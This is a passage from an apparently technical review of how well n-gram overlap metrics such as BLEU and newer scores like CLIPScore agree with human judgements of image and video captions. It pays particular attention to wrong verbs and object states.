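It depends on the second writer choosing that word in that form. If the second reference is "someone shuts the fridge", both candidates stay at 0.658, because "shuts" does not match "shutting". Callison-Burch and colleagues make the general point that BLEU handles synonyms and paraphrases only if they are among the references.

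Writers often describe the same action with different verbs. Aafaq and colleagues reproduce six references for one clip of an aeroplane. Four use "flying", one "soaring" and one "banked". A candidate that uses "gliding" gets no credit for its verb, and neither does one that uses "landing". A seventh reference might help, but nobody can know beforehand which verb a model will use.

More references can also create false matches, because BLEU takes n-grams from all of them at once. Imagine a kitchen with a closed refrigerator and an open drawer, and these two references:

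- the refrigerator is closed
- the kitchen drawer is open

The false candidate "the refrigerator is open" shares "the refrigerator" and "refrigerator is" with one reference and "is open" with the other, so its BLEU-2 is a perfect 1. The mismatch appears only at the 3-gram level, because "refrigerator is open" is in neither reference. Callison-Burch and colleagues warn that adding references makes such problems more likely. The risk is considerable for object states because a few words, such as "open", "closed", "on" and "off", apply to nearly everything in a room.

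### Averaging over a test set

Some evidence supports the defence that scoring errors on single sentences cancel out over a whole test set. When Papineni and colleagues kept only one randomly chosen reference for each of their 40 news stories, the ranking of their five systems did not change.

But averaging doesn't remove a consistent bias, and captioning models have a well-known bias toward what usually happens. In *FOIL it! Find One mismatch between Image and Language caption*, Shekhar, Pezzelle and colleagues (2017) report that an earlier team could answer almost half the questions in a popular set of questions about pictures without looking at the pictures. A captioning model with the same bias writes the usual verb for the scene, whatever the person in it is doing.

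Suppose every caption in a test set has ten words, and the man closes the refrigerator in 90% of the clips and opens it in the other 10%. One model copies the references but always writes "closing", so it is wrong about every clip in which the door opens. Only a tenth of the captions contain an error, so the n-gram precision is 1 − 0.1 · n/(11 − n), and BLEU-4 for the whole set is 0.968.

A second model describes every clip correctly, but in one clip out of five it writes "shutting" where the reference has "closing". Its BLEU-4 is 0.936, lower than that of the model that cannot recognise an opening door. A test set ten times as large would produce the same two scores, because neither is due to chance.

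A captioner's habit of getting verbs wrong is even harder to detect on real test sets, because many captions contain no action. Anderson and colleagues observe that captions of still pictures often have no verb, or have one that means little, as in "a train sitting next to it". Callison-Burch and colleagues recommend BLEU for tracking broad changes to a single system, but consider it inappropriate for detecting improvements in aspects of translation that it models poorly, or improvements that occur rarely in a test set. If a captioner learned to tell opening from closing, that would be an improvement of both kinds.

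### Telling a caption from a copy with one wrong word

The best evidence for overlap scores comes from tests of whether they rank a correct caption above a copy with one error. BLEU does so in the refrigerator example, where an exact copy of the reference scores 1 and the "opening" version scores 0.658. Even when the correct caption is not an exact copy, a candidate with "closing" will normally score higher than the same candidate with "opening" if the reference says "closing".

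Shekhar and colleagues built a large collection of such pairs, FOIL-COCO. They took human captions from COCO and replaced one noun with another from the same broad category, such as "bicycle" with "motorcycle". They used only nouns for objects that people had not labelled as present in the picture. To make the test hard, they kept the false caption for each picture to which a captioning model gave the highest probability. People still had little trouble with it, and the majority vote of three judges correctly classified 92.89 per cent of a sample of 984 captions as right or wrong.

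Hessel and colleagues used 32,000 of the test pictures to see how often each score ranked the true caption above the false one. They took the references from the other human captions of the same picture. Guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time.

| Score | One reference (%) | Four references (%) |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU-4 | 66.5 | 82.6 |
| ROUGE-L | 71.7 | 79.3 |
| METEOR | 78.8 | 85.4 |
| SPICE | 75.5 | 86.1 |
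| CIDEr | 82.5 | 90.6 |

CLIPScore, which compares the caption with the picture and needs no reference, reached 87.2 per cent.

So with four references, a wrong word usually lowers a caption's overlap score. Kilickaya and colleagues found something similar with 15,548 pairs of captions from another collection. The false caption in each pair had the wrong person or scene, or came from a different picture with a similar person or scene. BLEU gave the correct caption the higher score in 73 per cent of cases, ROUGE-L in 75 per cent and METEOR in 79 per cent. When only the scene had changed, the figure for BLEU was 62 per cent.

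There are two reasons not to expect the same success with actions and states in ordinary use. The first is that the references may not contain the correct word. Every replaced word in FOIL-COCO is a noun, and Shekhar and colleagues replaced a noun only if more than one of the picture's captions contained it, so at least one other caption always had the correct word. That isn't guaranteed for verbs. If the references use "shuts" and "pushes", neither "closing" nor "opening" matches, and two captions that differ only in those words get the same score.

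The other, more important reason is that the two captions in a FOIL pair have the same wording apart from the error. Any other differences from the reference lower both scores equally, so the wrong noun determines which caption scores higher. Captions from two different models also differ in wording, and those differences can easily affect the scores more than the error does.

Two harmless word changes are enough to make a true caption score lower than a false one. "The man is shutting the door of the white fridge" has n-gram precisions of 8/10, 6/9, 4/8 and 2/7, which give a BLEU-4 of 0.525, while the false "opening" caption scores 0.658. ROUGE-L is also higher for the false caption, at 0.900 compared with 0.800 for the true one.

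*Diagnostic Captioning* (Pavlopoulos, Kougia and colleagues, 2021), a survey of programs that write reports on medical images, shows that a wrong report can score higher than a correct one. Each of its examples pairs a correct paraphrase of a radiologist's finding with a wrong report that reuses the radiologist's words. In one example, taken from earlier work, the reference reports a pneumothorax, or air trapped around a lung. The paraphrase also reports it and scores 26.2 out of 100 on BLEU-4, while the wrong report, which begins "No pneumothorax is observed", scores 41.1. The wrong report also scores higher on METEOR (55.2 to 46.1) and ROUGE-L (81.0 to 66.3).

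Another of their examples involves a change of state. The reference describes an enlarged heart as "stable". The wrong report describes it as "decreased" and rules out the fluid in the lungs that the reference reports. The correct paraphrase describes an enlarged heart "without notable variation". BLEU-4 gives the wrong report 26.2 and the correct one 0. METEOR gives them 29.0 and 5.8, so its synonym matching doesn't help when a whole phrase replaces a word.

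A medical expert wrote that example for the survey, so it shows that such reversals are possible and not how common they are.

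## How well overlap scores agree with human ratings

Researchers check how often a score goes wrong by having people judge thousands of captions, scoring the same captions automatically and measuring how well the results agree. They use the human judgements as the standard, so their findings depend on what the judges saw and what they had to decide.

### What the raters had to decide

Berger and colleagues found five kinds of human evaluation in the papers they surveyed. People grade a caption on a scale, choose the better of two captions, answer a yes-or-no question about a caption, use a caption to pick out the right picture, or answer questions using only the caption. Choosing between two captions is the most common, closely followed by grading. Answering questions from the caption most resembles the situation of the man on the train, who has a question but no picture, but Berger and colleagues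 cite only one paper that did this.

Two of the standard sets of ratings use Flickr8k, a collection of 8,092 photographs that mainly show people and animals doing things. For Flickr8k-Expert, three experts graded each of 5,822 captions from 1 to 4. A caption gets a 4 if it has no errors, a 3 if it has one moderate error or a few minor ones, a 2 if it has a major error, and a 1 if it is unrelated to the picture. "The man is opening the door of the white refrigerator" would get a 3 or a 2, depending on whether the rater considers a reversed action a moderate or a major error, which the instructions leave open.

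For Flickr8k-CF, crowd workers saw a picture with ten captions and ticked every caption that could describe it. The instructions allowed errors in minor details. At least three workers judged each of 47,830 captions, and a caption's grade is the share of its judges who ticked it.

People wrote the candidate captions in Flickr8k-Expert for the collection, and a retrieval program then matched them to pictures, often the wrong ones. Much of a score's agreement with the experts can therefore come from recognising captions that belong to another picture. Kilickaya and colleagues observed this with SPICE, which identified irrelevant captions very well but could not effectively tell bad captions from somewhat better ones.

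Composite contains grades for 11,985 captions written by people and by two models. Its correctness scale runs from 1 (no relevance to the picture) to 5 (relates perfectly). As worded, the scale measures relevance more than truth. A caption that says a man is opening a refrigerator fits the description of a 4, "relates closely," even if the picture shows him closing it.

The raters for Pascal-50S did not see the picture. Vedantam, Zitnick and Parikh (2014), in *CIDEr*, showed them a reference caption and two candidates and asked which candidate was more similar to the reference. They did this for 4,000 pairs of candidates, comparing each pair with many references and taking the majority vote of three people for each comparison. They did not define "similar", though some raters commented that they had imagined the scene to choose.

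Vedantam and colleagues wanted to measure how closely a caption resembles what most people would write, and they stress that people don't necessarily like such captions best. A caption can also resemble a reference and still be false. If the reference is "the man is closing the door of the white refrigerator", a careful rater could judge either the "opening" caption or "someone shuts the fridge" to be more similar to it. These raters also can't tell when the reference itself has the wrong verb.

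Kasai, Sakaguchi and colleagues (2021), in *Transparent Human Evaluation for Image Captioning*, rated captions separately for precision (whether what they say is true) and recall (how much of the picture they cover). Their dataset, THumB, has 500 COCO pictures, each with one human caption and four machine captions. Four of the researchers did the rating, giving every caption one grade from 1 to 5 for precision and another for recall. The total score is the average of the two, minus small penalties for clumsy English, wordiness and offensive language.

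Under THumB, raters penalize an error only once. They lower the precision score, then mentally correct the error before judging recall. The "opening" caption would thus lose only precision, and "someone shuts the fridge" would lose only some recall. An uninformative caption such as "there is something on something" gets 5 for precision and 1 for recall. Of all these schemes, this one best fits the needs of someone who relies on captions.

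Human judgments of captions are less often collected as corrections. Berger, Abend and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Image Captioning by Mimicking Human Reformulation Feedback at Inference-time*, showed people a picture with a machine caption and asked them to fix any errors, including missing key elements, while changing as little as possible. The resulting collection, Reformulations, has 5,208 captions of 1,405 pictures. People left 864 of the captions unchanged. A good score should rate a corrected caption above the original.

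### Kendall's τ and agreement between people

Most of these comparisons use Kendall's τ, the measure of agreement that Chen and Cherry used for smoothed BLEU. As *Do learned image captioning metrics generalize?* (2026) explains it, one takes every pair of captions that people graded differently and checks whether the score puts them in the same order (a concordant pair) or the opposite order (a discordant pair). In its simplest form, with C concordant and D discordant pairs:

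τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

Suppose raters give the "shutting" caption a 4, "someone shuts the fridge" a 3 and the "opening" caption a 2. Of the three pairs, BLEU-4 ranks one correctly ("shutting" above "someone shuts the fridge"), ranks one wrongly ("opening" above "someone shuts the fridge") and ties the third ("shutting" and "opening"), so its τ is 0. METEOR correctly ranks "shutting" above "opening", which gives it two pairs right and one wrong, for a τ of 0.33.

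People do not agree perfectly with one another, so a score can hardly reach a τ of 1. Anderson and colleagues report a τ of 0.73 between human raters on Flickr8k. If we ignore ties, the raters put between 86 and 87 of every 100 pairs in the same order. BLEU-4 had a τ of 0.14 with the human grades, or 57 pairs in 100, where guessing would get 50. BLEU-1 and ROUGE-L reached 0.32, METEOR 0.42, CIDEr 0.44 and SPICE 0.45, all far below the human figure.

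These numbers depend heavily on the settings. Kilickaya and colleagues, who smoothed BLEU, report a τ of 0.35 on the same captions. Their Pearson coefficient, which measures how nearly the scores and grades lie on a straight line, was 0.59, and their Spearman coefficient, which compares ranks, was 0.44. BLEU's agreement with the Flickr8k experts can therefore look poor or respectable depending on which coefficient a paper reports, and Kilickaya and colleagues note that researchers have not settled on one. It is safest to compare scores only within one table.

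### The COCO contest of 2015

Developers mostly use scores to compare whole systems, hoping that errors on single captions cancel out. The largest early test of this comes from a 2015 captioning contest on the COCO photographs. The organisers collected 255,000 human judgements of captions from the 15 competing systems, captions written by people, and random captions. Three people answered each question.

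When they introduced SPICE, Anderson and colleagues averaged the ratings and the scores for each of the 15 systems and for the human captions, then calculated Pearson's correlation between the two across these 16 points.

| Score | At least as good as a human caption | Passes for human | Correctness | Detail | Similar to a human caption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU-1 | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.72 | −0.54 | 0.44 |
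| BLEU-4 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.58 | −0.63 | 0.30 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.65 | −0.55 | 0.38 |
| METEOR | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.86 | −0.10 | 0.74 |
| CIDEr | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.81 | −0.21 | 0.65 |
| SPICE | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.46 | 0.97 |

The first column comes closest to measuring overall preference. It shows how each score relates to the percentage of a system's captions that people found at least as good as a human caption. BLEU-4 had practically no relation to that percentage, at 0.05.

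The human captions account for part of the disagreement. People ranked them first, but CIDEr ranked them seventh and METEOR fourth. With only 16 points, one such misplaced point can greatly lower a correlation, so the 0.05 may understate how well BLEU-4 ranked the machines against each other. Still, only SPICE correctly identified the five best machines.

The 0.58 correlation with correctness counts in BLEU's favour. Systems whose captions shared more n-grams with the references also tended to make fewer mistakes, and a correlation this strong would seldom arise by chance in 16 data points. A developer in 2015 who chose the system with the higher BLEU-4 score would, more often than not, have chosen the one with more accurate captions.

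However, differences in BLEU-4 account for only about a third of the variation in correctness between systems (0.58 squared is 0.34). Every other score in the table, including BLEU-1, accounts for more.

The raters also graded the correctness of whole captions, counting wrong objects, colours and places together. A system that mistakes one animal for another probably gets more verbs wrong as well, so a score that reflects only the objects could still correlate fairly closely with overall correctness. It would not be useful for comparing two systems that recognise objects equally well and differ mainly in their verbs.

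The correlation of −0.63 with detail is harder to excuse. Systems whose captions people found more detailed tended to have lower BLEU-4 scores. This is expected because a true detail that no reference mentions only lowers BLEU's precision. Object states are often details of this kind. If the references have "a drawer", a captioner that writes "a half-open drawer" gives the reader useful information but will usually get a lower score.

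### Precision and recall in THumB

THumB repeated the comparison with stronger captioning models. The table gives the average human grades next to four automatic scores.

| Captions by | Precision | Recall | Total | BLEU | CIDEr | SPICE | CLIPScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 4.82 | 4.35 | 4.56 | 26.2 | 111.5 | 23.7 | 0.791 |
| VinVL-large | 4.54 | 3.97 | 4.25 | 33.3 | 141.8 | 26.4 | 0.784 |
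| VinVL-base | 4.47 | 3.95 | 4.21 | 32.3 | 138.4 | 25.6 | 0.779 |
| Unified-VLP | 4.35 | 3.77 | 4.06 | 31.6 | 128.5 | 24.3 | 0.771 |
| Up-Down | 4.29 | 3.50 | 3.88 | 28.4 | 110.7 | 21.0 | 0.746 |

All four scores rank the machines in the same order as the raters did. But the raters placed human captions well ahead of every machine, while BLEU ranks them last and CIDEr and SPICE rank them second to last. Only CLIPScore, which compares the caption with the picture, ranks them first, and only narrowly. On the public COCO leaderboard, which uses CIDEr, human captions ranked 250th when Kasai and colleagues wrote their paper. They doubt earlier claims that captioning models had overtaken people on COCO, because those claims rest on automatic scores like these.

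One of their examples is an image of a broken fire hydrant. Two machine captions, identical except for the verb, have the hydrant "spewing" and "spraying" water on a street. The human caption adds that the water is creating a rainbow. Raters gave all three full marks for precision, but gave the machine captions only 3 for recall because they left out the rainbow. CIDEr scored the human caption lowest, at 120.5, despite the added detail. The "spewing" caption scored 139.2 and the "spraying" caption 205.2, a difference of 66 points between two equally accurate verbs.

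These raters also penalize omitted actions. The machine caption "a woman standing behind a counter at a donut shop" got 5 for precision but only 3 for recall, because it didn't mention that the woman was selling doughnuts. Kasai and colleagues observe that machines often fail when something unusual is happening, such as a tennis player celebrating instead of hitting a ball.

On individual captions, the overlap scores correlate weakly with human ratings of both precision and recall. BLEU's Pearson correlation was 0.15 with precision and 0.04 with recall. Without the human captions, these correlations rose to 0.21 and 0.13. ROUGE-L reached 0.18 with precision and 0.07 with recall, and CIDEr reached 0.21 and 0.11.

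CLIPScore had the best correlation with human ratings of recall, at 0.28, but its correlation with precision was only 0.17, hardly better than BLEU's. A wrong verb is an error of precision. CLIPScore's correlation with the total rating was higher than BLEU's, 0.32 compared with 0.13, mostly because it reflects what a caption covers. Someone who wanted to catch reversed actions could easily overestimate CLIPScore by looking at that total.

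Kasai and colleagues report that the raters agreed well, with a Cohen's κ of 0.86 for precision and 0.82 for recall, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The second rater checked and adjusted the first one's grades instead of grading from scratch, which probably raised these figures. Still, a clear rubric evidently helps, and careless grading is unlikely to explain THumB's low correlations.

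### Five collections compared

The survey by Berger and colleagues brings these collections together. They tested 20 of the 71 automatic scores in the 314 papers they surveyed, all 20 of which researchers use regularly. The table shows how well the five dominant scores and some newer ones correlate with human ratings. Polaris is a collection of 131,020 ratings of captions from ten models.

| Score | Flickr8k-Expert | Flickr8k-CF | Composite | THumB | Polaris |
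|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU-4 | 0.308 | 0.169 | 0.306 | 0.104 | 0.462 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.323 | 0.199 | 0.325 | 0.187 | 0.462 |
| METEOR | 0.418 | 0.223 | 0.390 | 0.185 | 0.512 |
| CIDEr | 0.439 | 0.246 | 0.375 | 0.224 | 0.521 |
| SPICE | 0.449 | 0.244 | 0.404 | 0.210 | 0.509 |
| CLIPScore | 0.514 | 0.344 | 0.538 | 0.319 | 0.515 |
| BLIP2Score | 0.525 | 0.367 | 0.615 | 0.449 | 0.537 |
| Polos | 0.564 | 0.378 | 0.580 | 0.434 | 0.578 |
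| EnsembEval | 0.585 | 0.387 | 0.617 | 0.466 | 0.588 |

The THumB column uses Pearson's coefficient and the others use variants of Kendall's τ, so the figures can be compared within a column but not across a row. BLEU-4 is last in every column, tied with ROUGE-L on Polaris. The newer scores beat all five dominant ones, except that CIDEr is slightly ahead of CLIPScore on Polaris.

BLIP2Score, like CLIPScore, compares the caption with the picture. Polos is a model trained on human ratings, and EnsembEval is Berger and colleagues' own weighted sum of nine scores, with weights fitted to ratings from Polaris. A caption that appears in both the training and test ratings can make a score fitted to ratings look better than it is. *Do learned image captioning metrics generalize?* audits such duplicates.

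On Pascal-50S, Berger and colleagues counted how often each score agreed with the majority of raters. With five references, BLEU-4 agreed in 92.3 per cent of pairs in which one of two human captions belonged to a different picture. When both captions came from machines and described the same picture, BLEU-4 agreed in 57.3 per cent of pairs and CLIPScore in 71.2 per cent. Developers need the second kind of comparison far more often.

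BLEU-4 also agreed with the raters on 85.6 per cent of the pairs of one human and one machine caption. This seems to contradict THumB, but the machine captions in Pascal-50S come from five early systems, and the raters were judging resemblance to a human reference. BLEU could apparently distinguish human captions from machine captions as long as the machine captions were poor. *VCRScore* (2025), which tested captions from newer models, again found BLEU and ROUGE among the scores that correlated worst with human ratings.

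### Corrected captions

On Reformulations, BLEU-4 scored the corrected caption higher than the faulty original 49.8 per cent of the time, no better than chance. ROUGE-L reached 53.1 per cent, CIDEr 54.3, METEOR 66.3 and SPICE 67.6, while CLIPScore reached 80.8.

Most of the corrections added information rather than fixing errors, so the 49.8 per cent does not prove that BLEU misses errors. Berger and colleagues examined 100 of the changed captions in their correction study and found that people had added information in 73. The changes concerned an object in 51 captions, the setting in 29, an action in 18 and an attribute in 15. Of the 18 changes to actions, 11 added an action and 7 replaced one.

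So BLEU-4's result mainly confirms that it does not reliably reward a more complete caption, as its negative correlation with detail already suggested. Only the 7 replacements in the sample resemble the "opening" and "closing" case. If the sample is typical, about 300 of the collection's 4,344 changed captions are replacements. Testing the scores on these alone would be useful, but the survey gives only one figure for all corrections.

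### Verb overlap

Berger and colleagues also used captions from Polaris to measure how strongly the 20 scores correlate with one another, and a clustering program sorted the scores into three groups. BLEU, ROUGE, METEOR, CIDEr and SPICE fell into one group. Scores built on large neural networks, such as CLIPScore and Polos, formed another. The third contained only two scores, which count the verbs that the candidate and references share. One counts only identical verbs, and the other also counts verbs with similar meanings. Both had low correlations with all the other scores.

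The corresponding measures for nouns were in the same group as BLEU. This suggests that overlap scores depend largely on whether a caption gets the nouns right, and little on whether it gets the verb right.

Berger and colleagues left the two verb-overlap measures out of their table of correlations because they agreed only weakly with human ratings. The program that selected scores for EnsembEval did include one of them, but with a weight of 0.02, compared with 0.55 for Polos. These weak results could mean that verb overlap is a poor measure of whether the action is right. Captions often omit verbs, and writers choose different ones, so a measure that counts only shared verbs is bound to be noisy. The results could also mean that raters' grades depend little on the action. Both may well be true, and these data cannot show how much each contributes.

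### Why the ratings are an imperfect standard here

A score can correlate highly with human ratings and still fail to penalize false claims, because people do not always prefer the more truthful caption. In the correction study, Berger and colleagues trained a model on the human corrections and used it to rewrite captions by BLIP, a strong captioning model. Annotators compared the two versions without knowing which was which. On photographs from Flickr30k, the rewritten captions contained significantly more content that was not in the picture, but the annotators still preferred them overall, evidently because they were more complete.

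BLEU-4 fell by 6.5 per cent after the rewriting on Flickr30k, even though annotators preferred the rewritten captions overall. If the captions are meant for a blind cook or a robot, a lower score is arguably more appropriate, but BLEU-4 probably fell for the wrong reason, since it also falls when a caption gains true details.

Few of the rating schemes require raters to judge actions. Under the Polaris instructions, a caption earns points for any object it depicts accurately. In their example, the caption describes a man skateboarding with a dog behind him, the picture has no dog, and 3 out of 5 is given as an appropriate score. The THumB guidelines list objects, properties, occasions, locations and relations under precision, and raters use their own judgment about actions.

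The correction study asked annotators which caption used fewer wrong words for an object or an activity. This comes closer to rating verbs separately, but the question still combines them with nouns. Annotators also agreed least on this question, with a Fleiss' κ of 0.53, compared with 0.68 on which caption was more complete. For the BLIP captions, κ on the wrong-words question dropped to 0.34.

Most captioning papers don't give readers enough information to check how well overlap scores agree with human ratings. According to the survey, every captioning paper from 2010 to 2014 included a human evaluation, but such evaluations have become less common since large test collections appeared. Of the 314 papers surveyed, 94 had people judge captions. Only 19 of those reported whether their results were statistically significant, which matters because human evaluations usually cover a small part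 of the test set. Only 6 reported how well the annotators agreed.

The captions in these collections are also short, averaging 8.8 words in Pascal-50S, while current models write whole paragraphs. *Rigel* (2026) notes that the standard tests in general use short captions, and *BEiTScore* (2026) adds that these tests mostly reward a caption for fitting the picture as a whole.

Newer collections have begun to cover longer descriptions. In *CapArena* (2025), people choose between pairs of detailed captions, and the researchers compare scores with these choices both caption by caption and in the resulting ranking of models. They found that a score can match people's choices well on single pairs and still be biased towards certain models, which distorts the ranking. For video, *Similar Scores, Opposite Failures* (2026) reports that BLEU-4 could not separate the captions reviewers accepted from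 those they rejected. Researchers still report the old scores. *RubiCap* (2026), for example, includes BLEU, ROUGE and METEOR "for completeness" while acknowledging that they correlate weakly with human judgement on open-ended captions.

A rough calculation with Reformulations shows how little these tests depend on actions. Eighteen in 100 corrections changed an action. A score that ignored every verb but judged everything else in a caption perfectly would fail on at most those 18, and on fewer if some of them also changed something else. It would therefore get at least 82 per cent of the pairs right, more than CLIPScore's 80.8 and EnsembEval's 81.4, the best result in the survey.

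## Tests on captions of actions and object states

The ratings in the standard collections cover whole captions, so a score's agreement with them is little evidence of how well it handles actions. A more direct test is to correct only the wrong actions in a set of captions and measure how much the score rises.

### Correcting one kind of error at a time

In *Room for improvement in automatic image description*, van Miltenburg and Elliott (2017) ran this test on 1,014 captions that an early neural model had written for photographs from Flickr30k. They compared each caption with its picture and found that only 20 per cent were free of errors, while 26 per cent had nothing to do with the picture. They sorted the errors into 20 types. For each of the five most common types, excluding unrelated captions, they corrected only errors of that type, without looking at the references. Before any correction,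 the captions scored 17.8 out of 100 on BLEU-4 and 17.2 on METEOR.

| Type of error corrected | Errors found | Gain in BLEU-4 | Gain in METEOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour of clothing | 195 | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| Activity | 168 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Type of clothing | 104 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Gender | 98 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Scene, event or location | 91 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

About one caption in six described the wrong activity, yet correcting these errors raised BLEU-4 by only 0.7 points. In Post's tests on translations, ordinary differences in how researchers prepare text changed BLEU by about 1 point. A captioning team could therefore gain less from eliminating nearly all its activity errors than from tokenising its captions differently.

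The gain is also far smaller than the refrigerator example suggests. If every caption had ten words and matched its reference, except that one caption in six had the wrong verb, correcting the verbs would add about 5 points. Real captions differ from their references in many other words, so a corrected verb completes few longer n-grams. The corrected verb also has to match the one a reference writer chose.

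Correcting a gender error raised BLEU about twice as much as correcting an activity error, probably because nearly every writer calls a man "man" but writers describe what he is doing in different ways. METEOR, which accepts synonyms, rose more from activity corrections than from corrections of any other type of error.

The 0.7 is probably an underestimate. Van Miltenburg and Elliott changed as little as possible, left a caption alone if the correction required reordering the sentence, and left other errors uncorrected. The labels are also uncertain, because one person assigned nearly all of them. When a second person labelled a sample, the two agreed well on which captions contained errors, but only slightly more than half of the error types matched. The captions come from a now-obsolete model, so the error rates don't apply to current models.

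None of the 20 types covers object states. A caption with "open" in place of "closed" would presumably have been labeled "other", a label used only 20 times.

### Captions written from nouns alone

Another approach is to remove the visual evidence for the verb and see whether the score falls. *Generating captions without looking beyond objects* (Heuer, Monz and Smeulders, 2016) took a well-known system's captions for COCO photographs and kept only the nouns. A translation program trained to turn a shuffled list of nouns into a full caption then wrote new captions from them. Given "plate food table woman", for example, it should produce something like "A woman sitting at a table eating a plate of food". The program received no image, so it predicted every verb from the nouns.

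The guessed captions matched the references nearly as well as the originals did. Precision fell most for 2-grams, from 35.2 to 32.0 per cent, and by only 1.1 points for 4-grams.

The program may have scored this well because it guessed most verbs correctly. A woman at a table with a plate of food, for example, is usually eating. Or it may have guessed many verbs wrong, with little effect on the n-gram counts. Heuer and colleagues report only n-gram precision for these captions, so we can't tell which happened. Either way, a system that doesn't detect actions can score almost as well as one that does, at least on photographs of ordinary scenes.

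Their other experiment measured the most that verbs can contribute to the score. They replaced every verb in the captions and references with the same placeholder, so that any verb matched any other. This raised BLEU-4 by 1.7 to 2.6 points for the three systems they examined. Doing the same with nouns could roughly double the score. When they made all the nouns wrong instead, no 4-grams matched.

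### A robot that always says "bring"

A small study of robot captions shows that BLEU can also fail to rank captioning systems correctly by how well they describe actions, which makes these small effects matter more.

For *Caption Generation of Robot Behaviors based on Unsupervised Learning of Action Segments* (2020), Yoshino, Wakimoto and colleagues made 50 videos of a simulated household robot performing five kinds of action: bringing, putting, picking up, dropping and going to look at something. Crowd workers wrote 20 Japanese captions for each video. The researchers then trained four captioning models on the robot's motor and camera data. One model received the raw data. The "explicit" model received data already divided into recurring units of movement, the "implicit" model found such units during training, and the "hybrid" model combined both methods.

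They added human ratings because BLEU is a poor measure when word choices differ. Nine people watched the videos and graded the captions. The top three grades allowed increasingly serious errors about objects or surroundings. The fourth was for grammatical sentences with the wrong action and object, and the last was for ungrammatical sentences.

| Model | BLEU-4 | Ratings in the top three grades (%) |
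|---|---|---|
| Raw data | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Explicit | 8.4 | 65.0 |
| Implicit | 10.4 | 43.9 |
| Hybrid | 11.7 | 49.4 |

BLEU-4 ranks the hybrid model first and the explicit model third, but people clearly preferred the explicit model. The verb seems to explain the difference. In one video, the robot drops a toy dog from a table. The explicit model wrote "Drop the apple", which has the right action but the wrong object, and all nine raters gave it one of the top three grades. The implicit model wrote "Bring the sauce on the table" and the hybrid model wrote "Bring the cup on the table". All nine raters judged both to have the wrong action and the wrong object.

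"Bring" was the most common verb in the training captions, and Yoshino and colleagues found that the implicit model often produced similar sentences for different actions. These sentences can share n-grams with the reference captions even when they describe the robot's action incorrectly.

The ranking depends on only 20 captions per model, each rated by the same nine people. The raters were also lenient about wrong objects. Seven of the nine gave the top grade to "Pick up the sauce on the floor", although the reference had a teapot. The ratings are therefore poor evidence about whole captions, but more useful here because they depended largely on the action.

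### Object states in first-person video

In *OSCaR*, Nguyen, Bi and colleagues (2024) tested captions of object states directly. They chose video segments in which a person changes something, for example by opening, washing, cutting or mixing it. The test set has 500 videos, each with three captions of single frames and one caption of the change. The researchers compared LLaVA, an open vision-language model, with versions of it that they had trained further on captions of object states.

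The 13-billion-parameter LLaVA scored 3.72 out of 100 on BLEU, and the further-trained version of the same size scored 5.76. ROUGE-L rose from 24.0 to 25.8. GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that Nguyen and colleagues used as a judge, rated LLaVA's accuracy at 53.6 out of 100 and the further-trained version's at 82.9. BLEU and GPT-4V's ratings both rank the further-trained version higher.

That agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because GPT-4V also wrote the captions on which the researchers trained their model and drafted the reference captions, which people then checked and corrected. A model that learns to write like GPT-4V will share more n-grams with those references, whether or not it recognises states better. The same resemblance could also raise the scores it gets from GPT-4V as a judge.

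People preferred the trained model's captions. Seven evaluators compared seven models' captions of five videos and could choose up to two captions each time. They chose the trained model's caption 73.9 per cent of the time, more than twice as often as LLaVA's. But they chose the captions they thought best overall, and GPT-4V's accuracy grade also covered the whole caption, so neither result measures how often the model got the state right.

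A BLEU score of 5.76 cannot show this either. With a score that low, very few of a caption's 4-grams are likely to match the reference. If the words around "open" do not match, changing "open" to "closed" affects at most the number of matching single words.

### Accepted and rejected captions

The most thorough recent test used long, freely worded captions. In *Similar Scores, Opposite Failures*, researchers at Deccan AI had six current models caption 196 video clips, most under 30 seconds long. Each model wrote an overview, typically of 64 to 95 words, and a separate timeline that described the clip one short interval at a time.

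Trained annotators watched each clip and corrected every material error in the captions. They accepted an overview if it needed no correction. Otherwise, they rejected it, labelled the kinds of error and wrote a corrected version. Of the 1,144 verdicts on overviews, 752 were acceptances and 392 were rejections.

The researchers then scored each overview with BLEU-4, using the other models' approved overviews of the same clip, whether accepted or corrected, as references. A useful score should be higher for accepted captions than for rejected ones. They measured this with the AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen accepted caption scores higher than a randomly chosen rejected one, with a tie counting as half. Perfect separation gives an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

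| Score | AUC | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU-4 | 0.510 | 0.473–0.546 |
| CIDEr-style score | 0.528 | 0.488–0.567 |
| BLEU-4, corrected captions as the only references | 0.479 | 0.431–0.529 |
| CIDEr-style score, corrected captions as the only references | 0.518 | 0.475–0.562 |
| Length, with shorter captions scored higher | 0.524 | 0.486–0.562 |
| Model judge that watched the video | 0.558 | 0.519–0.597 |

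BLEU-4 scored the accepted caption higher 51 times in 100. Its average was 0.358 for accepted captions and 0.355 for rejected ones. The CIDEr-style score did about as well as always choosing the shorter caption. Only the model judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was reliably better than guessing, and only slightly. It was also one of the six captioning models.

The number of references does not explain the result. A clip with many rejected captions has different references from a clip with few, so the researchers also compared accepted and rejected captions of the same clip using identical references. In that comparison, the AUC for BLEU-4 was 0.520, and it was 0.500 when only corrected captions were used as references.

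This result is expected, given how BLEU is calculated on long captions. One wrong word in an otherwise perfect 80-word caption lowers the score by about 3 BLEU points, and 34.7 per cent of the rejected overviews needed changes to fewer than six words. Differences in phrasing between two models easily affect the score more than such errors do.

BLEU-4 was only slightly better at ranking whole models. Qwen3.8-27B had the third-highest average score of the six, but reviewers accepted only 54.1 per cent of its overviews, the smallest share. Part of its advantage came from resembling Qwen3.8-Max, a model from the same family whose captions were among its references. When the researchers scored every model against three references from other families, Qwen3.8-27B dropped to fourth, still ahead of two models whose overviews reviewers accepted more often. The rank correlation between BLEU-4 and the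 acceptance rate was 0.60, but with six models a value that high can easily arise by chance.

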